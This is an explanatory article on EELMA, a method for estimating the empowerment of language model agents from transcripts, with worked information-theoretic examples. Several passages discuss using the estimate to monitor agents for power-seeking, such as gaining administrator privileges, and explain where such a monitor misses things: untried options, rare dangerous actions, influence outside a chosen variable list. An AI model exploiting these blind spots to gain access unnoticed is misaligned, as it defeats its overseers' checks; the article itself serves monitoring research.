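# Estimating the empowerment of language model agents on the web, with tools and in text games

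## What is empowerment, and why measure it in language model agents?

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure, in bits, of how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. Computing it doesn't require specifying the agent's goal. An agent has high empowerment when different actions reliably lead to different outcomes, and zero when its choice of action makes no difference to the outcome. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it in *Empowerment* as a general-purpose utility function for animals and artificial systems. Since 2025, researchers have also estimated it for language model agents, chiefly with EELMA, a method from Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) that uses transcripts of what an agent read and did.

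A language model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model receives text, such as a description of a web page and an instruction to find the cheapest printer in a shop. It writes a reply, and the surrounding software extracts a command from the reply, such as clicking a link, typing a word or calling a tool, and carries it out. A new page loads and the loop repeats. The incoming text is the observation, the command is the action, and the environment is whatever the commands act on. The agent's policy is the probability that it chooses each action. A rollout is a recorded run of the loop.

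Theorists usually describe such a loop as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Most uses of the model add a reward, a number that measures how well each step serves some task, but empowerment doesn't depend on it.

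### Mutual information

Suppose somebody watches an agent in a state s and tries to guess the state that will follow. Mutual information is the amount by which learning the agent's action improves the guess, on average. The exact version rests on entropy, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, describe as the average surprise at an observation. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a draw among four equally likely pages 2 bits, a certainty none. The mutual information between the action A and the following state S′ is the entropy of the following state, minus the entropy that remains for someone who knows the action:

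I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

In terms of probabilities, the same quantity is

I(A; S′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a) · log₂ [ p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s) ]

The sum runs over every action a and every next state s′. The policy chooses a with probability π(a | s), and p(s′ | s) is the probability of s′ for an observer who knows the policy but has not yet seen the action.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets the first term of the subtraction as the diversity of the states an agent reaches and the second as the unpredictability of its actions' results. If a broken site redirects an agent at random, the agent will see many pages, so the first term will be high. But the second term will be equally high, so the mutual information will be zero.

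### Potential empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues proposed that sugar for a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee and a bank balance for a person all provide options. With more money, for instance, a person can do more things. Counting the available actions would be a crude measure of options, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several. For example, someone who sees only the page can't tell whether it was turned with the left hand or the right.

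So they treated the agent's actions as a signal that goes out into the world, and its later sensor readings as the signal that comes back. Engineers rate a communication channel by its capacity, the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can produce. Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as the capacity of this channel from action to sensor. For a sequence of n actions and the sensor reading n steps later, it is

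E = max I(A₁ … Aₙ; Sₙ)

where the maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the action sequences. This is potential empowerment. The agent's own habits drop out of it, since the maximum already covers every way of choosing. It depends on where the agent stands, how the environment responds and which actions exist.

*Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) describes an agent that lives on a line with N positions, perceives its own position, and can jump to any position in one move. Its potential empowerment is exactly log N bits, and is lower if the agent can only step to a neighbouring position. Noise also reduces empowerment. With two actions and two outcomes, empowerment is 1 bit if the actions are perfectly reliable, but only about 0.19 bits if the wrong outcome occurs a quarter of the time.

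According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), empowerment without noise is the logarithm of the number of distinct sensor states that the possible action sequences lead to. With noise, calculating it requires an iterative procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and soon becomes impractical because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

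Two choices in the 2005 definition look odd for an agent that reads web pages. First, the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance, whereas a web agent reads each page before it clicks again. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) therefore takes the maximum over policies that react to everything that has happened so far, and measures information about the whole trajectory instead of its endpoint. Second, the definition counts only effects that the agent perceives. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but Klyubin and colleagues don't count this toward the patient's empowerment unless the patient perceives the result, directly or indirectly. Later work often measures influence on the state of the environment instead.

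### Effective empowerment

Capacity is the amount of information an agent could send through its actions with some controller. Capdepuy distinguished this from the amount the agent does send with the controller it has. Myers, Ellis, Levine and colleagues (2024) called the second quantity effective empowerment in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which studies artificial assistants that try to increase a human's influence over events. Their reason for preferring it was largely practical, since they had samples of the current behaviour but none from the more capable policies that a maximum would have to include.

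Ji, Levine and colleagues restated the distinction between potential and effective empowerment in *The Geometry of Empowerment* (October 2026), remarking that recent work does not always keep the two apart. For a hiker, they say, potential empowerment is highest at the peak, where every trail is open, so a hiker who seeks it climbs up and stays there. A hiker has effective empowerment by going down different trails on different days. In their formulation, potential empowerment is the largest effective empowerment that any behaviour could achieve from the same starting state.

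Both papers also replace the fixed horizon of n steps with a random one. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the future state tends to be: under the convention that Ji and colleagues use, it lies one step ahead on average with γ = 0.5, and nine steps ahead with γ = 0.9. They differ in what they take as the input. Ji and colleagues use a "skill", a label that selects a whole way of behaving. Myers and colleagues use the single action the agent takes now, and EELMA follows them, so effective empowerment here means

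I(A; S₊ | s), under the agent's actual policy

with S₊ the state at the randomly chosen later step.

This measure is harder to interpret when it is applied to recordings. Klyubin and colleagues note that mutual information is symmetric and therefore has no causal direction, while capacity assumes complete control over the input. Suppose an agent instructed to buy a printer clicks "Printers" and, five steps later, "Add to basket". The first click is informative about the full basket partly because it made the second click possible, and partly because the instruction led to both clicks. Unless the state includes the instruction, effective empowerment mixes the first click's effect with the correlation produced by the instruction.

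### A page with four links

On a web page with four links that reliably lead to four different pages, an agent's click determines which page it reaches. The mutual information between the click and that page therefore equals the page's entropy. An agent that clicks each link a quarter of the time has an effective empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, looking one click ahead.

A second agent clicks one link 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other three, which gives each of those a probability of one in thirty. Its effective empowerment is

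0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂ 30 ≈ 0.14 + 0.49 ≈ 0.63 bits

Potential empowerment is 2 bits in both cases, because both agents face the same four links and the second could also spread its clicks evenly across them. Raising 2 to the power of each agent's actual empowerment in bits gives the equivalent number of equally likely pages, which is four for the first agent and about one and a half for the second.

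If two of the links lead to the same page, three distinct outcomes remain, so potential empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. An agent that clicks each link equally often achieves only 1.5 bits, because it lands on the shared page half the time. To reach 1.58 bits, it would have to click each of the two links to that page half as often as either of the others.

Unreliable links also lower the number. Suppose there are four pages again, but a click opens the right one only 70% of the time and each of the wrong ones 10% of the time. Clicking each link equally often now yields 0.64 bits, which is the most any way of clicking can achieve. The agent that seldom varied its clicks on the page with reliable links scored nearly the same. The effective figure alone therefore can't distinguish an agent that has full control but seldom varies what it does from one that varies its clicks as much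 as it can on a site that often opens the wrong page.

The average also hides large differences between single actions. Each action in a state has its own state-action score, which is how far that action shifts the distribution of future states from what an observer expected in that state:

score(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · log₂ [ p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s) ]

For the second agent on the reliable page, the usual click scores 0.15 bits and each rare click scores 4.9. The average of these scores, weighted by how often the agent makes each click, is the 0.63 bits above. The rare clicks score high only because they are rare, regardless of what is on the pages they open.

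### Why counting fails on text

In the four-link page example, every probability was given, but for a real agent they must be estimated. Counting how often each action in each state led to each later state works only if there are few possible states and each recurs many times. Text doesn't meet this condition because two visits to the same page may differ by a timestamp or a phrase. The visits are then counted as two different states, each seen once, with no record of what any other action would have led to.

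EELMA avoids the tally by training a model to match each moment in a transcript with its true future.

### Two reasons to want the number

The usual way to find out what an agent can do is to write tasks, write a check for each, and count successes. This is expensive, and it measures only what the task writers thought of. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2026), the EELMA paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, compares measuring empowerment to judging an athlete's versatility instead of their score in one sport. An agent that can steer towards many different outcomes should do well at many tasks, including tasks nobody has written yet. Measuring empowerment mostly saves work on grading, because the agent still has to be doing something to produce a transcript.

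Salge and colleagues conjectured that influence over the future goes with success at a broad range of goals, and Ji and colleagues partially proved it. In their setting, an agent has a repertoire of skills, learns a randomly drawn reward function, and picks the skill that best suits that function. If the number of states is finite and the rewards favour no state over another in advance, the mutual information between skills and future states puts a lower bound on the agent's expected reward.

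However, this lower bound does not tell us which starting points are better. Ji and colleagues construct one starting point with two destinations that the agent can reach dependably, and another with three that it sometimes confuses. The first has more empowerment, but the second is better for adapting to a random reward. If the rewards favour particular states, the guarantee no longer holds, and empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the benefit is close to zero. Real tasks have rewards of this kind, since people don't send a web agent to a page drawn at random from the whole site. Whether empowerment tracks success on these tasks therefore has to be tested by experiment.

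The second reason to measure empowerment is to detect when an agent is gaining power. A monitor normally needs a list of warning signs, such as a changed permission or an attempt to read a password file, but an agent may gain influence in a way that is not on the list. In a small grid world that Ji and colleagues simulated, a key gives access to areas that are otherwise closed. An agent that maximises potential empowerment picks up the key, although it gets no reward for doing so and nobody told it that keys are valuable. The hope is that the same calculation would pick out credentials, money or administrator rights.

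Jinyeop Song began EELMA in the winter 2024–25 cohort of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors in AI alignment. His mentor was Max Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington. *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, the project's page at MATS, warns that agents with access to real-world tools may develop power-seeking behaviour, and says that nobody has an empirical way to measure power in them. A formal definition of power existed for Markov decision processes, but applying it to a language model agent would require first inferring the whole process, which the page describes as intractable. Its main example is an agent that gains elevated system privileges. It argues that the agent will show increased empowerment because it can now affect more future states, even if nobody has marked privilege escalation as a concern.

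This argument is sound for potential empowerment if the new privileges let the agent reach new outcomes. But EELMA estimates effective empowerment, which rises only if the agent then uses those privileges in more than one way.

The 2025 plan had two phases. The first would take ten weeks to build the estimator and test its accuracy. The second would study power-seeking from March to May, then spend the months until August training agents to be helpful with less power. MATS's *EELMA*, a news page on the project, also describes the method as a way of "quantifying POWER of LM agents".

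The paper released in September 2025 has a different emphasis. The abstract of the version listed at NeurIPS 2025, another machine learning conference, begins with the need to evaluate "agentic capability" and the cost of doing so with human-specified tasks. Its main result is that empowerment correlates strongly with average task performance in two text games and in web browsing. The abstract mentions monitoring at the end, as a further use of empowerment.

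Song and colleagues revised the paper for ICML in May 2026, adding environments in which agents call tools and making a more modest claim. The revised abstract describes the metric as complementing measures of task success, instead of calling it a "general-purpose metric", and no longer uses the word "monitoring". They kept the idea of monitoring in the lay summary, which describes the method as automatically highlighting moments when an agent gains unexpected access or influence. Neither abstract mentions training agents to seek less power.

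The two uses also require different evidence. The claim about capability can be tested by checking whether agents that perform better on tasks have higher average empowerment estimates. Testing the claim about power requires checking whether the estimate changes within a single run when the agent acquires something new. Estimates could have a high average correlation with task scores without showing such a change.

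## What counts as an action and a resulting state in text?

On the page with four links, the actions and outcomes were obvious. A real agent produces one long transcript of instructions, page text, reasoning and commands. To calculate empowerment from it, one must first decide which stretches of text are actions and which describe a state. These decisions can change the result from zero to many bits, even if the agent's behavior is the same.

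### Tokens, messages and commands

The action of a language model agent could be a token, a message or a command. Tokens are the words, parts of words or single characters in which the model writes. A message is the model's reply to one observation and is often several sentences long. The command is usually a short phrase at the end of the message.

EELMA works with one action per turn. The web experiments in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* use WebArena, a sandbox of working websites, including a shop, the shop's administration panel, a discussion forum and a code-hosting site. The agent can click an element, type into a field, hover, press keys or scroll. It can also open, switch and close tabs, go to an address, move back and forward, or stop and give an answer. To click, it gives the number of an element on the current page. The same command, such as "click 1534",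 can therefore mean different things on different pages, so an estimator needs the page as well as the command.

Suppose the four links are numbered 11, 12, 21 and 22, and the agent clicks each equally often. If every digit is a token, the word "click" carries no information about the next page, and each digit carries 1 bit. Mutual information always adds up across the parts of an action, provided each part is conditioned on the parts before it. The total is therefore 2 bits at either level, but the average is 2 bits per command and only 0.67 bits per token. A wordier command format would lower the average per token without changing what the agent can do. Counting in tokens also shortens the horizon, because an agent that may reach another part of the site within nine commands may still be in the middle of a sentence after nine tokens.

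Tokens are a more natural unit when the agent's work is the text itself. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that suggests code to a human programmer, with the aim of increasing the human's empowerment. The state is the program text so far. The assistant proposes a continuation, and the human accepts or rejects it and then adds a token, or declares the program finished. Every action except finishing makes the text longer, whereas a web agent's command usually replaces one page with another. The human's effective empowerment is the mutual information between their next token and the text that comes later.

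The remaining option is to treat the whole message as the action. If the software reads only the command, the rest of the message can't affect the next page, so message and command carry the same information about it. They can differ in what they carry about later pages. Suppose an agent always begins by clicking the search box, but first writes down which of four products it has been told to find. The click carries no information because it never varies, while the message carries 2 bits about the product page that the agent will open later. Some of this may be real influence, because an agent that can reread its plan may follow it, but some of it only reflects the agent's instructions.

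The choice is easier for an agent that talks to customers. The whole reply is the action, because the customer reads all of it and may respond to any word.

### Where the reasoning belongs

Chain-of-thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In the EELMA experiments, the agent is prompted to reason step by step and then name a single action. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* treats this reasoning as part of the policy. The agent chooses an action given the state and a prompt, which includes the system instructions, any memory of earlier steps and the chain-of-thought. The mutual information is conditional on the state alone, so it averages over the reasoning the agent might have produced in that state.

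Counting the agent's reasoning as part of the action or the state is worse. If it is part of the action, the agent's stated plans inflate the empowerment estimate, as in the search box example. Including it in the state instead makes the estimate fall to nearly zero, however much the agent's clicks accomplish. This is because an action can't carry more information than its own entropy, and a click has almost no entropy left once the state includes "so I will click Printers".

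Under EELMA's choice, switching off an agent's reasoning can also change its effective empowerment, even if the environment stays the same. That is reasonable for a measure of what an agent does with its options. Potential empowerment does not change as long as the available commands stay the same.

### The latent state, the latest text and the history

The latent state is the true condition of the environment. For a web agent, this includes the shop's database, whether the agent is logged in, and which page the browser is showing. The definition of effective empowerment uses this state, but a transcript contains only observations. EELMA therefore estimates how much information an action carries about a later observation, given the current observation.

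In WebArena, the main part of an observation is the page's accessibility tree, a simplified outline that lists the page's text and the elements an agent can use. The software cuts the tree at 4,096 tokens, so the agent doesn't see changes its actions make beyond that point. It also doesn't see results that appear somewhere else, such as a message to another user, unless it later opens a page that shows them.

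Opening a tab or following a link also changes what the agent reads next, but it doesn't change the shop. The 2 bits on the four-link page came from actions like these, since the clicks only determined which page the browser displayed. Klyubin and colleagues would count this as empowerment, because they included effects on an agent's own perception. Someone worried about an agent changing permissions might prefer to leave the browser out of the state and count only changes to the site.

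#### Two sentences, one state

Text is often redundant. For example, "Agent is located at x=2, y=1" and "agent stands at x,y=2,1" describe the same position. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* measures this redundancy as the entropy of the observation given the latent state.

Redundancy alone does not change the true mutual information. Suppose each of the four pages can appear in ten equally likely wordings, and the wording does not depend on the click. If the click is unknown, there are 40 possible texts, with an entropy of 5.32 bits. Once the click is known, there are ten, with an entropy of 3.32 bits, so the mutual information is still 2 bits.

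Counting can underestimate or overestimate empowerment when pages contain timestamps. If the starting page has a timestamp, each visit counts as a new state with only one recorded click, so the tally gives zero bits. If the starting page is always identical but every later page has its own timestamp, each result occurs after only one click. The tally then gives the full 2 bits, even if all four links lead to the same page. An estimator for text has to learn to ignore such differences, and EELMA was tested on this with paraphrased observations in two games.

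When the future state is a random number of steps ahead, a timestamp or step number can show the observer how far ahead it is. This makes it easier to work out which action came first, so the estimate may rise even though the agent has gained no control.

#### One text, two states

With hidden state, the converse of redundancy, the same text appears in conditions that differ in what the agent can do. Suppose a page with four links looks the same whether or not the agent's login has expired. Each link opens a different page if the agent is logged in, but all four lead to the login form if it isn't. An agent that clicks the links equally often has 2 bits of empowerment when logged in and none when logged out.

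An estimator that uses only the page text can't separate the two conditions. If each condition holds half the time, a click leads to the login form with probability 1/2 and to each of the four pages with probability 1/8, so the entropy of the resulting page is 2 bits. Once the click is known, 1 bit of uncertainty remains about whether the agent was logged in. The estimate is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 bit in both conditions. This is correct on average, but it doesn't show the change in empowerment that a monitor is meant to detect.

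Knowledge of a password is harder to handle because it isn't part of the website. In one version of the WebArena experiment, the agent isn't logged in automatically and must find its credentials on a separate page. The login form looks the same whether or not the agent has found them. Suppose half of the agents that reach the form have read the password and type it correctly, while the other half guess and fail. An observer who sees only the form then gains 1 bit of information from the typed password, because it reveals whether the login will succeed.

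When the state includes what each agent has read, one-step effective empowerment is zero both for agents that know the password and for agents that don't. The first group always gets in and the second never does, so the typed text doesn't improve a prediction of the outcome within either group. But an agent that knows the password could choose to get in or stay out, which gives it 1 bit of potential empowerment, while an agent that doesn't know it has practically none. In this example, the 1 bit of effective empowerment estimated from the form alone comes from mixing the two groups, and it disappears when the state is described more accurately.

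#### The whole history

One way to recover the hidden conditions is to use the full history of observations and actions as the state. The history shows whether the agent has opened the password page. The plan for EELMA on the project's MATS page suggested a similar approach, giving "web browsing patterns or code modification histories" as examples of states to embed.

Histories almost never repeat, so the estimator has to generalise from similar ones. A history may also contain information the agent can't use. Some agents in the EELMA experiments remember only the last step, so a password they read ten steps ago is in the transcript but no longer in their prompt. The history also includes the agent's own past actions, which is a more serious problem.

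### When the text records the action

At each step, the prompt for a WebArena agent contains the accessibility tree, the page's address, the objective and the previous action. Including the previous action can help the agent avoid repeating a click that did nothing. But if an estimator treats the whole prompt as the resulting state, it will overestimate empowerment, because the prompt identifies the action even when the action had no effect on the page.

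Suppose the next observation O′ contains a copy of the action A. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the uncertainty about the action that the observation removes:

I(A; O′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | O′, s) = H(A | s) − 0

Anyone who reads the copy knows the action, so the second term is zero. The formula then reduces to the entropy of the agent's choice, which doesn't depend on what the action does to the environment. For example, if all four links on a broken page lead back to the same place, an agent that clicks them equally often has no empowerment. But with the previous action in the observation, it appears to have 2 bits, the same as on the working page.

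The scores of single actions have the same problem. Each becomes log₂ 1/π(a | s), so if the agent clicked one link 90% of the time, its rare clicks would score as high on the broken page as on the working one. A monitor that searched for high scores would find the agent's most unusual commands, including ones that failed.

How much a single field distorts the estimate depends on how far ahead the estimator looks. A field that records the previous action reveals the current one only if the sampled future is the next step. Suppose one sample in ten falls on the next step, and the agent keeps clicking the dead links at random. The observer doesn't know how many steps have passed, so the copied action gives only about 0.02 bits of information about the current action. If half of the samples fall on the next step, it gives 0.45 bits. If the text also contains a step number, the observer can tell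 when the copied action is the right one, so the copy gives 0.2 bits even if only one sample in ten falls on the next step.

A full transcript lacks this protection because the action stays in it permanently, so the agent on the dead page appears to have 2 bits at every distance. The program text of Ellis and colleagues has the same property. They use the entropy of the human's next token as an upper limit on empowerment, and the two are equal if the later text contains that token. This is partly justified here, because writing a program consists of adding text to it. But a programmer who is equally likely to call a variable "count" or "total" gains 1 bit from the choice, even though the program will do the same thing either way.

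#### The fields that EELMA embeds

EELMA converts its inputs into lists of numbers, called embeddings, before it compares them. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* gives these inputs as the current observation, the action and a future observation, and explicitly excludes goals. However, the template for a WebArena observation combines the accessibility tree with the address, the objective and the previous action, and the paper doesn't specify whether the estimator receives all of this or only the tree. The exclusion of goals suggests that the objective was removed, but finding out whether the previous action was removed too would require checking the released code.

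Whether the state should include the objective is less clear than whether it should include the previous action. Suppose half of the agents in a shop are told to buy a printer and the other half to read its reviews, and every agent clicks accordingly. The click carries 1 bit about the next page if the state omits the objective, and none if the state includes it, because the click is then fully predictable. Omitting the objective therefore counts differences between the agents' instructions as empowerment, while including it means that an agent that reliably follows its instructions in the same way every time has no effective empowerment. For a comparison with task success, omitting it seems preferable, since an agent that ignored its instructions and always clicked the same link would score zero, but the estimate then depends on how varied the tasks are.

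One way to detect a recording problem would be to run the estimator on an environment where commands have no effect but the text keeps its usual format. The estimate should be zero, and any excess beyond the estimator's ordinary error would have to come from the text.

### Choosing which differences count

Deleting the previous action from the observation is easy, but the page itself can contain other copies of it. A shop may repeat the search term after a failed search, a form displays what the agent has typed, and a web address often contains the query. A tool's error message may also include the faulty request, which matters for the results in customer-service environments.

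Free text makes these copies very large. There are 26¹⁰ strings of ten letters, so an agent that types one at random into a search box makes a choice with 47 bits of entropy. If the shop replies that it found nothing and repeats the string, the reply contains all 47 bits. By the definition, the agent then has far more empowerment over this page than over the page with four links. The calculation is correct, since the agent determines which of 26¹⁰ texts will appear, but the differences between those texts don't matter to anyone.

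Somebody therefore has to decide which differences between states matter. Formally, this means choosing a function f that keeps some features of the future state and discards the others, and measuring

I(A; f(S₊) | s)

Discarding features can lower the mutual information but can't raise it. If f keeps only the products that a search finds, the random strings all have the same result, and the 47 bits become zero.

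Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, had to make this choice when they trained agents to seek states with high potential empowerment. They warn that an agent may otherwise obtain a high value by disturbing variables that it can control but that don't matter. One of their environments, Crafter, is a survival game in which the player collects materials, makes tools, fights, eats and drinks. Their version has 17 actions and describes each situation with 1,345 numbers, but they measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, the items it carries.

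They left out health, hunger and thirst because these would give the wrong incentive. An agent with a lot of empowerment over its health can bring it to many different levels, including low ones, so learning to injure itself would count as an additional skill. People want health to stay high, but a variable that always has the same value contributes nothing to mutual information. Restricting the measure to the inventory avoids this problem. It also ties the measure to resources from the outset, which matters for interpreting the finding that such agents gather resources.

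In a second environment, a simulated four-legged "ant" can kick a ball around an arena. Ji and colleagues defined the resulting state either as all 42 variables, including the angles of the ant's joints, or as the ball's position alone. An ant could gain empowerment under the broader definition by assuming many postures, but under the narrower one a posture counts only if it affects the ball. In a third environment, where a gripper handles three cubes, they defined the state as the nine coordinates of the cubes' positions.

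For a web agent, the counterpart of the inventory might be the contents of an account, the files it can open, its permissions or its balance. Such a list is shorter than a set of tasks with a check for each, and nobody has to say which balance or permission would be good. But it weakens one argument for using empowerment as a monitor, that nobody has to list the warning signs in advance. If the list includes only permissions and money, the estimate may miss an agent that gains influence by befriending an administrator. Including everything would avoid that omission, but text typed into the search box would then dominate the estimate.

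EELMA has no explicit list and relies on its embeddings to separate important differences from trivial ones. An embedding model trained on ordinary text tends to place paraphrases close together, which helps with redundancy, but it may not separate two long pages that differ only in the words "logged in as administrator". Further training on transcripts adjusts the embeddings to capture whatever helps match a moment in a transcript with what happens later. A new permission may help with this, but so does a trivial detail such as a copied search term.

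In Crafter, Ji and colleagues restricted which variables count as outcomes, but not the information available to the agent when it acts, so it can still see that it is hungry. An estimator for transcripts could similarly use a detailed description of the present, including whether the agent is logged in, and a restricted description of the future that leaves out copies of the agent's commands. This would remove the recording problem without hiding the login. It wouldn't help with the password, because an agent that knows the password and always uses it has only one outcome, however well the estimator describes the state.

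## How are rollouts sampled, and what do they leave out?

An estimator learns only from the rollouts it is given. Two researchers who define actions and states the same way can still get different estimates for the same agent if they give it different tasks. EELMA uses recordings of agents working on tasks, so its estimates depend on the agents' habits and the mix of tasks.

### The runs behind the estimates

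*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* uses two text games as well as WebArena. In Gridworld, the agent moves around a small grid and pushes boxes out of its way to reach a goal cell. In the Tower of Hanoi, it moves disks between three rods until they match a goal arrangement, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

Song and colleagues used 800 game rollouts to test the estimator's accuracy. To compare agents, they collected 1,600 rollouts of a 4-by-4 Gridworld with six boxes and 800 of a Tower of Hanoi with four disks, each with a random start and a random goal. Generating these rollouts with Qwen2.5-72B, the largest open model they tried, took about 24 hours for Gridworld and 12 hours for Tower of Hanoi on four GPUs. Training the estimator took about four hours on one GPU.

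The random starts matter because an estimator has to compare different actions taken in similar situations. Four disks on three rods have only 81 legal arrangements, so 800 runs visit most of them repeatedly. But an agent and six boxes can be arranged in about 80,000 ways on a 4-by-4 grid, even if the boxes are interchangeable. Each of the 1,600 runs would have to visit 50 new arrangements to cover them all once, so the estimator has to generalise.

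There are fewer rollouts for WebArena. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3 each have 105 or 106 on the discussion forum and between 180 and 187 on each of the other three sites. To make the runs more varied, Song and colleagues also ran the agents on extra goals written by language models. They included these extra runs in the empowerment estimate but not in the average reward.

The extra goals are easy to add because they need no check for success. However, the model that writes them influences which parts of a site the agent visits, so the estimate still depends partly on a list of tasks, which empowerment was supposed to avoid. The empowerment estimate and the average reward also come from different mixes of tasks.

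In the text games, Song and colleagues found that the estimates settled after about 10,000 training steps, half the maximum they allowed. Training longer on the same runs would therefore add little, and it can't supply situations or actions that the runs don't contain.

### How far ahead the future lies

EELMA pairs each moment in a run with a later state from the same run. It picks the number of steps between them, k, at random with probability

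P(k) = (1 − γ) · γᵏ, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* gives a value for γ only in its calculation of potential empowerment for the Tower of Hanoi, where γ is 0.9. At this value, the sampled state is nine steps ahead on average, but the distance varies widely. One draw in ten has k = 0 and returns the current state, which contains no information about the action. About half of the draws are within six steps, and one in eight is 20 or more steps ahead.

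This sampling gives lasting effects more weight than brief ones. Suppose an agent clicks four links equally often, and each leads to a different page where the agent then stays. The click determines the future state in every draw except those with k = 0, so the score is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 bits. If all four pages instead lead directly to the same checkout page, the click affects the future state only when k = 1, which happens in 9% of draws, so the score is 0.09 × 2 = 0.18 bits.

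A run can also end before the sampled future step. Successful WebArena runs averaged only about 14 to 22 steps, depending on the model and the site. When eight steps remain, 39% of draws with γ = 0.9 fall past the end. Whoever computes the estimate must then either draw again, which shortens the horizon, or use the final page, which gives that page extra weight. Using the final page makes the estimate depend more on the task, because the task largely determines where a successful agent stops.

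### An agent that never varies scores zero

Using an agent's own runs has some awkward consequences that follow from the definition of effective empowerment. The examples below use invented numbers, not results from the EELMA experiments.

If an agent always takes the same action in a state, an observer learns nothing new from seeing that action. The probability of each future is the same whether or not it is conditioned on the action, so the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is zero. An agent that always clicks "Printers" on a page has 0 bits of effective empowerment there, whether the page has four links or a thousand.

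A setting called temperature can have the same effect. Language models usually choose their words at random from a probability distribution, and temperature controls how strongly they favour the most likely option. Suppose a model picks one link with probability 0.7 and each of three others with probability 0.1. If the links reliably lead to different pages, the click carries 1.36 bits of information about the next page. Halving the temperature raises the probability of the favourite link to 0.94 and reduces the information to 0.41 bits. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks that link and the information falls to zero, although the website and the model's training are unchanged.

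This makes it hard to compare agents. One that has worked out which link is right may click it every time and score zero, while a less capable agent that tries all four scores 2 bits. The zero applies only to a single state, however, and a consistent agent can still act differently when its goal changes. EELMA doesn't give the estimator the goal, so varied goals can produce a positive score for an agent that never acts at random.

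### Goals can link actions to futures they don't cause

Suppose an agent receives one of two equally likely goals, finding a printer or finding a lamp. It always begins by moving the mouse over a picture of the product, which does nothing on this site. Then it uses the search box and ends on the right product page.

An observer who doesn't know the goal expects each product page with probability 1/2. After seeing the mouse movement, the observer knows which page the run will end on. The movement therefore scores

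log₂ (1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit

about the final page, although it has no effect. If someone forced the agent to move the mouse over the other picture, it would still search for the product in its instructions.

Now suppose the agent finds the product only half the time and otherwise ends on the home page. The mouse movement then scores 0.5 bits, and it would score zero if the agent always failed. The score rises with the success rate even though the movement never influences anything, so a correlation between estimated empowerment and task success doesn't by itself show that the estimate measures control.

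Actions that do have an effect can also get too much credit. For example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with its goal three steps to the left or right, walks straight there and stays. With γ = 0.9, its first step carries 0.9 bits about its later position. But if a coin toss decides the first step, an agent that goes the wrong way turns round and arrives two steps late, so the forced step carries only about 0.02 bits. Almost all of the 0.9 bits came from the goal, which determined both the first step and the destination.

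Giving the estimator the goal would remove this link, but an agent that always takes the same actions for a given goal would then score zero. The estimator can measure an action's effect only if the action varies for some reason other than the goal.

### Options the agent never tries are invisible

Suppose an agent on a shop's administration page uses three links equally often, and each reliably leads to a different page. Its effective empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. An account upgrade then adds ten more links, including one that deletes every customer record. If the agent keeps using the same three links, its effective empowerment stays at 1.58 bits. Its potential empowerment rises to log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits, but the transcripts don't show what the new links do.

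Rare choices are also easy to miss. If an agent presses a button on 1% of its visits to a page, and each of 182 runs visits the page once, there is a 16% chance that no run includes a press. If it presses the button once in a thousand visits, the chance is 83%. Missing these choices hardly affects estimates of typical behaviour, since they add little to the average, but it is a serious problem for monitoring power, because the most dangerous options may be the ones a well-behaved agent almost never uses.

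Extra goals can give the agent a reason to visit neglected parts of a site, but a person or model first has to propose a goal that requires an option missing from the rollouts.

### Branching from a saved state

A more direct approach is to save the environment at a chosen moment, force an action, let the agent continue, and then restore the saved state and try another action. Because the experimenter picks the action, the agent's goal can't influence the choice. The experimenter also sees what happens after actions the agent would never choose, and can apply the Blahut–Arimoto procedure to the resulting probabilities to find the mix of first actions that carries the most information.

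The main drawback is cost. Suppose a page offers 20 commands and the experimenter wants 30 continuations of each. The forced command needs no model call. If the experimenter draws k in advance with γ = 0.9 and stops there, each continuation needs 8.1 further calls on average. One state therefore takes

20 × 30 × 8.1 = 4,860 model calls

For comparison, 182 ordinary runs of 18 steps take 3,276 calls. Branching from a single page would take more calls than recording an agent on all the tasks for a site, and branching from 100 pages would take nearly half a million.

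Even 30 continuations per command leave a noticeable error. If the 600 endings fall into ten types, simple counting gives an average estimate of roughly 0.2 bits for a page where the command makes no difference, because the endings differ by chance. Doubling the number of continuations halves that error.

A sandbox can be restored after each forced action, but a live website can't be once an email has been sent or a purchase made. Commands that contain free text can't all be listed, so someone has to choose which ones to try. The agent may also behave unusually after a forced action, because its history then contains an action that contradicts its own reasoning. A language model could instead predict what each forced action would do, which avoids restoring the site but makes the estimate depend on the predictions.

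Branching takes little compute in small games. To calculate potential empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi, Song and colleagues sampled future arrangements by making repeated moves from a starting arrangement, without needing a language model to choose the moves. They then ran the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm until the result changed by less than a millionth of a bit.

### Random rollouts

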